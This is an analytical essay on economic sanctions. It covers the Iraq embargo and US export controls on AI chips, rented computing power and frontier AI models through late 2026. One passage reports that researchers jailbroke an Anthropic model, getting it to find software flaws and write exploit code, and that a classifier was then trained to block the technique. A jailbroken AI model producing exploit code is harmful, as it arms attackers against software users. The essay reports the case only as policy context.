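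Iraq stayed in Kuwait despite the embargo. Webster saw no assurance that the hardship would change Saddam's mind, and the American-led coalition attacked after five and a half months, well short of the one to two years Hufbauer and Schott thought the embargo would need. Even if they were right, an embargo that slow leaves the invader in control of the territory in the meantime, and the countries imposing it have to hold their coalition together.

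The case is nearly useless as a test of deterrence, because nobody had threatened Iraq with a total embargo before it invaded Kuwait. Saddam would have had trouble predicting one, since the Soviet Union, long his main arms supplier, voted for it, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier.

#### Disarmament

After the war the Security Council said it would keep the embargo until Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. George López and David Cortright argued in Foreign Affairs in 2004 that this worked. In their account, Iraq accepted weapons inspections and, in 1994, recognised its border with Kuwait to escape sanctions. The loss of oil income also kept Saddam from rebuilding his army, and they report that military spending fell by about 90% from its 1989 level. Import controls blocked parts he would have needed for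 new weapons.

The findings of American inspectors after the 2003 invasion support them. Iraq had no significant stockpiles of banned weapons. The inspectors also concluded that Saddam's overriding aim had been to get the sanctions lifted, and that he had hoped to resume some weapons work afterwards.

The case that sanctions limited what Iraq could spend is stronger than the case that they won its concessions. Iraq had just lost a war, inspectors were destroying weapons on site, and American aircraft were overhead. Much of the disarmament happened in 1991, soon after the defeat.

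Washington also weakened Iraq's incentive to comply. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam was in power, and in 1997 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, rejected the view that disarmament alone should end them. That left Iraq little reason to open its files, and it stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998. The embargo and the inspectors had largely solved the weapons problem by then, but Iraq's secrecy helped persuade Washington that it still had the weapons, and the United States went to war over them in 2003.

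By then the embargo was leaking. From late 1996 Iraq could sell oil under UN supervision to pay for food and medicine, and it sold about $64 billion worth. A UN-appointed inquiry led by Paul Volcker found in 2005 that Saddam's government had also earned about $11 billion by smuggling, much of it through Jordan, Syria and Turkey. Jordan and Turkey were American partners, and Washington mostly tolerated the smuggling through them, as Early's theory would predict.

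#### The dispute over the deaths

Iraq had imported most of its food, and the embargo took away the income that paid for it. The 1991 bombing wrecked the power stations that ran the water and sewage systems. Saddam rejected UN offers in 1991 to let him sell some oil for food and did not accept such a scheme until 1996. Anyone estimating the death toll has to account for all three causes.

The best-known count came from a 1999 survey by UNICEF, the UN children's fund. UNICEF reported that deaths of children under five in southern and central Iraq had more than doubled since the late 1980s, from 56 to 131 per thousand births. It calculated that about 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. Earlier that year, Richard Garfield, a public health researcher, had estimated a lower toll of at least 100,000 deaths, and more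 probably 227,000.

Surveys of Iraqi mothers after 2003 covered the same years and found no such surge. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli reviewed them in BMJ Global Health in 2017 and concluded that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 survey. The government wanted the embargo lifted, and its officials had helped carry out the survey. A smaller survey in 1995 had also suggested about half a million child deaths, but researchers who went back to the families could not confirm many of the reported deaths.

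The older figures still circulate. Early writes that the sanctions contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths, and quotes Albright telling an interviewer who put such a number to her that "we think the price is worth it". The half-million figure is probably wrong by a wide margin, because it comes from a survey that the Iraqi government helped to run, and several later independent surveys contradict it and agree with one another. But the later surveys measured child deaths, which are only part of what people suffered. Even if child mortality in Iraq only stopped falling while it fell in neighbouring countries, some children died who would otherwise have lived.

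Whether or not the figures were true, they helped France and Russia argue for easing the embargo and encouraged later governments to prefer narrower sanctions aimed at rulers, their banks and their weapons. A ruler who controls the hospitals and the statistics can use his people's suffering against the coalition, so he has less reason to relieve it.

Rulers under less complete sanctions also shift the hardship onto ordinary people. Peksen (2022), in *International Sanctions against Violent Actors*, describes how North Korea's government uses luxury goods and better salaries to keep senior officials and officers loyal while ordinary people face shortages. He finds robust evidence that sanctioned governments, particularly less democratic ones, become more repressive, partly because hardship leads to protests.

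Narrower measures have a better record in at least one setting. Peksen reports that in African civil wars between 1989 and 2005, which he studied with Lisa Hultman, arms embargoes reduced battle deaths and economic sanctions increased them. He thinks the economic sanctions often failed to weaken the armed groups, and that groups that aren't weakened may fight harder to win before more sanctions or an outside intervention arrive.

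## Restrictions on AI chips and computing power since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the processors that train and run the most capable AI models. Three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Defenders of the restrictions argue that they can succeed without Beijing's agreement, as long as China ends up with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. An arms embargo can work in a similar way, because fighters with fewer weapons do less damage even if the embargo doesn't change their minds.

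The aim has stayed the same under a new president. In a rule issued in November 2026, the Trump administration wrote that it would "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Leakage undermines denial less than it undermines deterrence. An embargo deters nothing if the target loses less from it than it gains from the forbidden act, but every chip withheld still reduces the computing power the target can add. Suppose that without controls China would add 100 units of computing power a year, 80 from imports and 20 from its own factories. If controls stop the imports, but smuggling and renting recover 30 units, China adds 50 units, half of what it would have added without controls.

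Denial loses its effect if Chinese factories replace the lost imports. Suppose the loss spurs them to make 10 extra units in the first year, 20 in the second, and so on. By the fifth year China is adding 100 units a year again, and by the ninth it has made up the whole shortfall. Denial in this case delays China, and its value depends on whether the delay matters. A capable model also requires more than computing power, and Chinese developers have stayed fairly close behind American ones with less of it.

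### Why computing power can be restricted

A handful of companies control the supply of advanced AI chips, whereas dozens of countries sell oil. Nvidia designs most of the chips sold on the open market, with AMD a distant second. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes those machines. Other essential tools come from American firms and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

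The United States can restrict most of this supply chain without its allies' agreement. It claims authority under its foreign direct product rules over certain foreign goods made with American technology or tools, and every leading chip factory uses American tools. A coalition consisting only of the United States therefore covers close to 100 percent of the supply of the best chips.

The number of chips needed also makes the restrictions easier to enforce. Training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. But individual chips are attractive to smugglers because they are small and can cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Unlike coal, chips can also be used from another country. Engineers in Beijing can train a model over the internet using a data centre in Malaysia.

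### The controls in order

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips, and for tools and American staff going to China's advanced chip factories |
| October 2023 | New limits catch slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Controls on fast memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing |
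| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20, in effect a ban |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to allow sales of the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | A new rule sets the conditions for H200 sales |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries, and for data centres renting to Chinese companies |

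The first rules covered AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. The bureau limited both a chip's speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the bureau's 2023 rule restricted them. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip with fast memory, which made it better at running models than at training them.

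The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended controls further up the supply chain, to the memory and tools that Chinese chipmakers need. A month later, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip exports to the rest of the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, countries and companies that accepted security conditions would be able to get large clusters of chips, and others would face limits. Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce them.

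#### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20 chips to China. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, this time for a 25 percent share. The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20 on the government's measure of processing power.

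The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for such chips with case-by-case review. Exporters have to show that:

- sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer;
- shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
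- the buyer screens its customers to keep out banned users;
- an independent American laboratory has tested the chips.

These conditions limit how far China can catch up, but they don't ask the Chinese government for anything.

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. The sellers had not shipped any of the chips by that date, and Nvidia has since stopped supplying H200s to China.

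#### The rule of November 2026

The administration issued the rule on renting computing power on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, calls it the largest expansion of these controls under Trump so far.

One part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The other part applies worldwide and requires a licence if a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about twenty other countries. The limit also covers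 chips already in foreign data centres, and operators that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after the administration stopped enforcing it.

The limit is 12 million points on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H200s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed it. The clusters that train leading models are far larger, so anyone renting out enough chips for serious training will need permission.

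### What the controls cost the United States

Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year ending in January 2025, 13 percent of its revenue. The H20 ban in April 2025 left it with chips it could not sell elsewhere, and it took a $4.5 billion charge. Nvidia now tells investors to expect nothing from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

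The lost sales overstate the cost, because Nvidia has had more orders for its best chips than it could fill. The January rule's condition about American orders makes sense only if chips are scarce. When they are, Nvidia can sell the processors it cannot sell in China to American customers instead. Toolmakers are more exposed to losing Chinese sales. ASML got more than a third of its sales from China in 2024 and expects about 20 percent this year, though part of that fall reflects growth elsewhere and the end of a rush of Chinese orders.

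Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. He says Chinese developers would keep building their software around American chips, and Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, would lose the customers it needs to improve. The argument is serious because a country that still depends on American chips can be threatened with losing them later. But selling more chips conflicts directly with the aim of denying them to China, and the approach works only if Beijing lets its companies stay dependent.

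So the cost to the United States has been modest, and much smaller than that of a broad embargo. The losses fall on a few firms, as those from the 1980 grain embargo fell on farmers, and Nvidia has had unusually good access to the president. In 2025 it led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers for chips.

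The controls have also divided the administration. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the bureau to issue it. ("Super intelligence" has been the American government's official term for AI since Trump signed an order renaming it.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before about the Commerce Department's delays. That month Trump also ordered action against suspected chip smugglers for the third time in a year, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposed it, according to Business Today.

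A scandal at Nvidia then shifted the balance. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, whom American intelligence officials believed to be a Chinese asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later after Trump lobbied the directors. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist.

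### Whether the allies hold together

The United States imposed the first controls alone, and the other two countries that make essential chipmaking tools followed within a year. Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type than the extreme-ultraviolet machines it had already kept out of China. In return, the United States exempted equipment from both countries when it extended its authority over foreign-made tools in December 2024.

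Dutch and Japanese rules were still looser than the American ones. Engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep maintaining machines they had sold to advanced Chinese factories, work that Washington had forbidden to American citizens in 2022. The Match Act, now before Congress, would give American officials a period to negotiate with allies, then require the officials to impose the controls on foreign companies even if the allies had not agreed. An earlier draft banned foreign firms from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one makes them ask for American permission, Eastland reports. The United States tried something similar over the Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, and its allies defied it. It has more leverage over chipmaking tools, because the Dutch and Japanese governments already accept the basic restriction and their countries' machines contain American parts.

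Taiwan matters mainly because of TSMC, which stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with American rules. TSMC later made processors for another Chinese company, Sophgo, that were found in Huawei's AI chips. American officials believe Huawei obtained more than two million of these processors this way. Taiwan added Huawei and its main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, to its own export control list in June 2025, and the November 2026 rule makes foreign chip factories check more carefully who designed the chips they make. Taiwan did not oppose the restriction, so this was a failure of checking rather than cohesion, but it may have given China more AI processors than smugglers did.

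The nearest thing to a formal coalition is Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a joint declaration in San Francisco with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. In the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories describe protecting sensitive technologies as a shared endeavour and propose five working groups, on subjects from innovation policy to supply chain cooperation. Business Today reports that they also committed to stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of AI technology with military or intelligence uses.

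The declaration's signatories do not include the Netherlands, home to the only company that makes the best chipmaking machines, or Taiwan, home to the company that makes most of the best chips. The declaration refers to cooperation in enforcing the signatories' "respective policies", which leaves each government to decide what to restrict, whereas CoCom had agreed lists. Much of Pax Silica is about reducing the signatories' dependence on China, particularly for rare earths. That could make them less afraid of Chinese retaliation and so more willing to restrict exports later.

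The day after Singapore signed, Washington named it one of five countries with a high risk of diversion. The two moves are compatible, since a partner with a busy port and many data centres may need closer checks. But they show that the coalition has done little to replace American orders with common rules.

### Smuggled chips and rented computing power

The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The low figure would supply a few laboratories. The middle one is more than the roughly 100,000 chips with which Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024, then among the largest in the world. But smuggled chips go to many buyers, so few of them are likely to be used together on one model.

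A single supplier can change the estimate a great deal. Johnson cites reports that the former Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion in deals between her company and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Assuming $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. China would have received 30,000 if smugglers diverted a tenth of them and 150,000 if they diverted half, which is more than the middle estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

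Renting is easier to measure and probably at least as important. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced chips, and data centres there rented them to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's total AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard. China would lose that share if all such rentals ended and it found no replacements.

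Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers built their latest models with Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy. If he is right, the restrictions have failed to keep even the best chips from China's leading laboratories. But he made the claim in a social media post, and it does not establish how many chips each company had, which matters more for denial than whether it had any.

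The Commerce Department now says much of this renting was illegal all along, because its 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review calls this surprising, since the rule did not mention rented computing and companies had built a large business on the assumption that it was allowed. The bureau had given some notice in guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that exporters still needed licences for chips meant for companies based in China, wherever the chips went. Either way, the government left the practice alone for three years, so it should not expect buyers to fear its next rule very much.

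The November rule also has limits. It does not cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power inside the United States. A company could also rent fewer than 758 H200s from each of several unconnected data centres. That would be adequate for running finished models but awkward for training a large one, and if the company linked the data centres, they would count as one. The rule depends on sellers finding out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to answer, the bureau presumes that the seller knew the chips were for a restricted use.

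Technology may help curb smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a tracking or monitoring mechanism. Nvidia and its industry group had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible, but Nvidia has since announced that some foreign cloud companies will have to use its software for locating its processors.

Renting chips to Chinese customers provides more leverage than legal sales or smuggling. A government can order a data centre in Singapore to cut off a customer within days, whereas a chip in China keeps working for years after relations break down. The United States has chosen to close off rental access because it undermines a policy of denial, although China's dependence on rented chips would be useful in a policy of deterrence.

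### China's own chips

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI processors, called Ascend, and SMIC makes them without ASML's best machines. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports later that year implied higher figures, with about 300,000 of its best model in 2025 and a plan for 600,000 in 2026. Even that plan was well below the number of American chips Washington had approved for China by May. Huawei's early output also relied partly on processors from TSMC and on memory it had stockpiled before the 2024 controls, so it overstates what Chinese factories could make alone.

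DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training its next model, V5, in 2027, Business Standard reports. It reportedly tried to train an earlier model on Huawei chips in 2025 but went back to Nvidia. Other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's CUDA software, which their engineers have used for years. If V5 arrives on time and performs well, it will be the best evidence yet that China can replace American chips in frontier AI. Another return to Nvidia would suggest that the controls will remain effective for several more years.

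Beijing has discouraged its own companies from buying chips that Washington allows. After the United States agreed to license the H20 in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned its security and pressed companies to avoid it. In early 2026 officials told companies to buy H200s only when they had a special need. None of the nearly 880,000 approved chips had reached China by May. American paperwork and testing may also have slowed sales, but companies normally collect scarce goods as soon as they can, which suggests that Beijing's pressure played a part.

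This resembles the 1930s pattern that Mulder describes, in which a government that fears losing a supply pays extra to do without it. China's ambitions for its own chip industry predate the controls, just as German plans for self-sufficiency predated the League, and Beijing's 2015 industrial plan already set targets for domestic chips. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to share the government's goal, because a cloud provider that cannot count on Nvidia's next shipment has to try Huawei's chips even if they are worse.

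Beijing's refusals can also be a bargaining tactic, meant to get better chips or to persuade Washington that the controls no longer work. Chinese companies kept renting Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests they still needed them. The missing H200 sales are weak evidence of the effect of American denial, because in 2026 the Chinese government was withholding those chips from its own developers.

### What China was asked to do

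The Biden administration justified its controls by citing China's military modernisation, weapons programmes and surveillance of its own people. It did not say what China could do to have the controls lifted, so they lacked the known threshold required in Eaton and Engers's model, as did the freeze on Japan in 1941. They also could not deter, since they were already in force. Omitting such conditions made sense as a policy of denial, because a government that wants a permanent lead cannot offer to lift its controls in exchange for concessions.

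In 2025 the Trump administration began using the restrictions as leverage in trade talks with China. When it allowed H20 sales again, Bessent called the ban a "negotiating chip" in the talks, and Lutnick linked the decision to China's supply of rare-earth magnets. In the truce that followed that autumn's rare-earth dispute, Washington also suspended, until 9 November 2026, its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms, according to the bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes an understanding behind the truce that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing.

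The United States offered relief in exchange for minerals that China had withheld, without requiring any change to China's AI development or armed forces. The controls were useful for bargaining only in that they helped undo China's retaliation, some of which they had provoked. China made no known concession in return for the H200 decision of December 2025, for which Nvidia had lobbied for months.

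Reversals weaken a threat in two ways. Beijing becomes less afraid that the next control will last when Washington lifts one without getting anything in return, and it doubts that good behaviour protects it when Washington adds one during a truce. Suppose Beijing once put the chance of new chip controls at 90 percent if it cut off rare earths and 30 percent if it did not. The threat's force came from that 60-point difference. If the reversals lower the first figure to 70 percent and the November rule raises the second to 50, the difference falls to 20 points and the threat loses two thirds of its force.

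American officials had complained for months that rare earths were arriving too slowly, and they would answer that China broke the agreement first. They may be right, but neither government has published terms precise enough for the other to know when it has complied.

Policy reversals weakened the effort to deny China chips mainly by giving it chances to buy them, and less through what they signalled. In each gap between rules, China bought chips that it still has, including H800s in 2022 and 2023 and H20s after that. Meanwhile, the threat of another ban kept pushing Chinese companies towards Huawei. A consistent ban would have withheld more chips, and consistent sales might have kept China more dependent on American suppliers, at least until Beijing stepped in.

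#### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the rule on renting took effect. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account called the meeting "positive and constructive" and said the two sides would draw up an action plan for stable relations and cooperate more on AI and drug control. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned chips. Trump did not withdraw the rule, and Xi announced no retaliation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the truce, which the two leaders had extended in September, runs until 10 January 2027. They planned to meet again in Miami in December.

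Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Xi showed restraint because officials in Beijing saw that other parts of the administration were behind the new restrictions and decided to protect their relationship with the president. This is likelier than that China thought the rule tolerable or expected to get round it. Trump gave the officials some grounds for their decision. Asked before the trip about divisions in his administration, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He also told Fox News that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A target that can hope for relief by flattering one official has less reason to make concessions to the government as a whole.

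#### The bills in Congress

Congress may take some of these decisions away from the president. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to them. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would make it permanent. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January was milder. It gave Congress 30 days to block individual licences, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.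 A separate Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department license the renting of computing power. The chairmen of three House committees had asked for it to go into the defence bill too, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*, but it was not among the three measures that lawmakers cleared in December.

A statutory ban would deny China the chips more reliably, because neither Nvidia nor Xi could persuade the president to lift it. Miller credits Congress with making the American threat against nuclear programmes credible in the same way. But under the nonproliferation laws, governments could keep American aid by avoiding specified actions, while the ban on Blackwell chips would apply whatever China did. It would also stop the president from offering those chips in exchange for a concession, unless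 Congress included a way to lift the ban early. An 18-month ban would expire in mid-2028, close to when Trump has suggested he might allow the sales anyway.

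## Restrictions on access to AI models

Once a chip has reached a Chinese buyer, neither Nvidia nor the US government can take it back. Access to most of the leading American AI models is easier to withdraw, because the developer keeps the trained model on computers it controls or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can cut off a customer by refusing further requests, and the customer keeps only the answers it has already received.

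Models are also easier to replace than chips. Chip factories take years to build, but a rival developer can publish an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the copies. A rival can also imitate a model by training its own on that model's answers.

### Three ways to shut customers out

The simplest restriction is by country. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, does not serve customers in China. Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere, such as in Singapore, so in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it does not serve. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule works best against large companies whose ownership is public, because smaller buyers can hide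 behind a reseller or a shell company.

A developer can also release a model only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic did this with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It first offered Mythos to a group of partners "to secure the world's most critical software" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Vetting keeps out unintended users better than the other methods, but it also excludes nearly everyone else, including most of the people who defend computer networks.

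None of these measures is tied to a demand on the Chinese government, so they are a form of denial rather than deterrence. Until June 2026, developers also chose most of them themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers learned in training, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few vetted partners.

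At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

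Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

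In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, including the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt Fable 5. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

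By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In a letter that Bloomberg saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

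#### What the documents establish

The government did not publish the order at the time, so the public account comes from copies reporters saw and from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg reported, in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be right if the letter named the risk without offering evidence of it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence.

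Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, a foreign intelligence service could have produced this exploit with another model despite the order. But the test covered only the flaws in one report, so it does not show that Kimi can match Mythos 5 with Mythos's safeguards off. A government might also reasonably worry that a more serious jailbreak would follow the first.

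Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether it had held other models, including open-weight ones, to the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order rescinded (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

The claim that Washington was punishing Anthropic is an inference, based on the Pentagon's decision earlier in the year to blacklist the company for refusing to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reports the speculation without endorsing it. The quick settlement counts against the theory. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, which makes the sudden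 reversal harder to explain on technical grounds alone.

The department's legal authority is also uncertain. It treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. If a court agreed that the department had exceeded its powers, the US government would probably need a new law before it could credibly threaten such restrictions again.

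### OpenAI's limited release

On the day Lutnick eased the order, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, but limited access at the administration's request to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

No order compelled OpenAI to do this. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for giving the government early access to powerful models, and OpenAI may have wanted to help shape it. But OpenAI's main rival had just lost its best product over a weekend, so OpenAI probably did not regard the request as entirely optional. The clearest sign that the June order against that rival deterred anyone is therefore the behaviour of OpenAI, another American company, and a count of imposed restrictions would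 not include it.

The chip rule of November 2026 gives officials another way to restrict access to AI models. It also requires a licence when remote computing power is used to train or supply models for companies from China and other listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

### How foreign governments and rivals responded

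The order came three days before the G7 summit in Evian, France, where the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working lunch. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models that Washington could switch off overnight.

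Newsday (2026) reports that Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of these models, and that he wanted democracies to keep them from authoritarian governments. He objected because the restrictions also applied to France. He asked Washington for access and promised more money for French AI companies in case it refused.

At a summit, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). They reached no binding agreement.

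Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament who had just resigned as armed forces minister, as saying that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals had been piloting it. If he meant the new models, they had had access for at most three days, so the hospitals cannot have come to depend on them.

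Rival developers used the order to promote their own models. The day after it was issued, China's Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as free of borders. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think the timing was no coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but the order only helped the companies market models they were already developing, since training a competitive model takes much longer than a day.

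### How close the substitutes are

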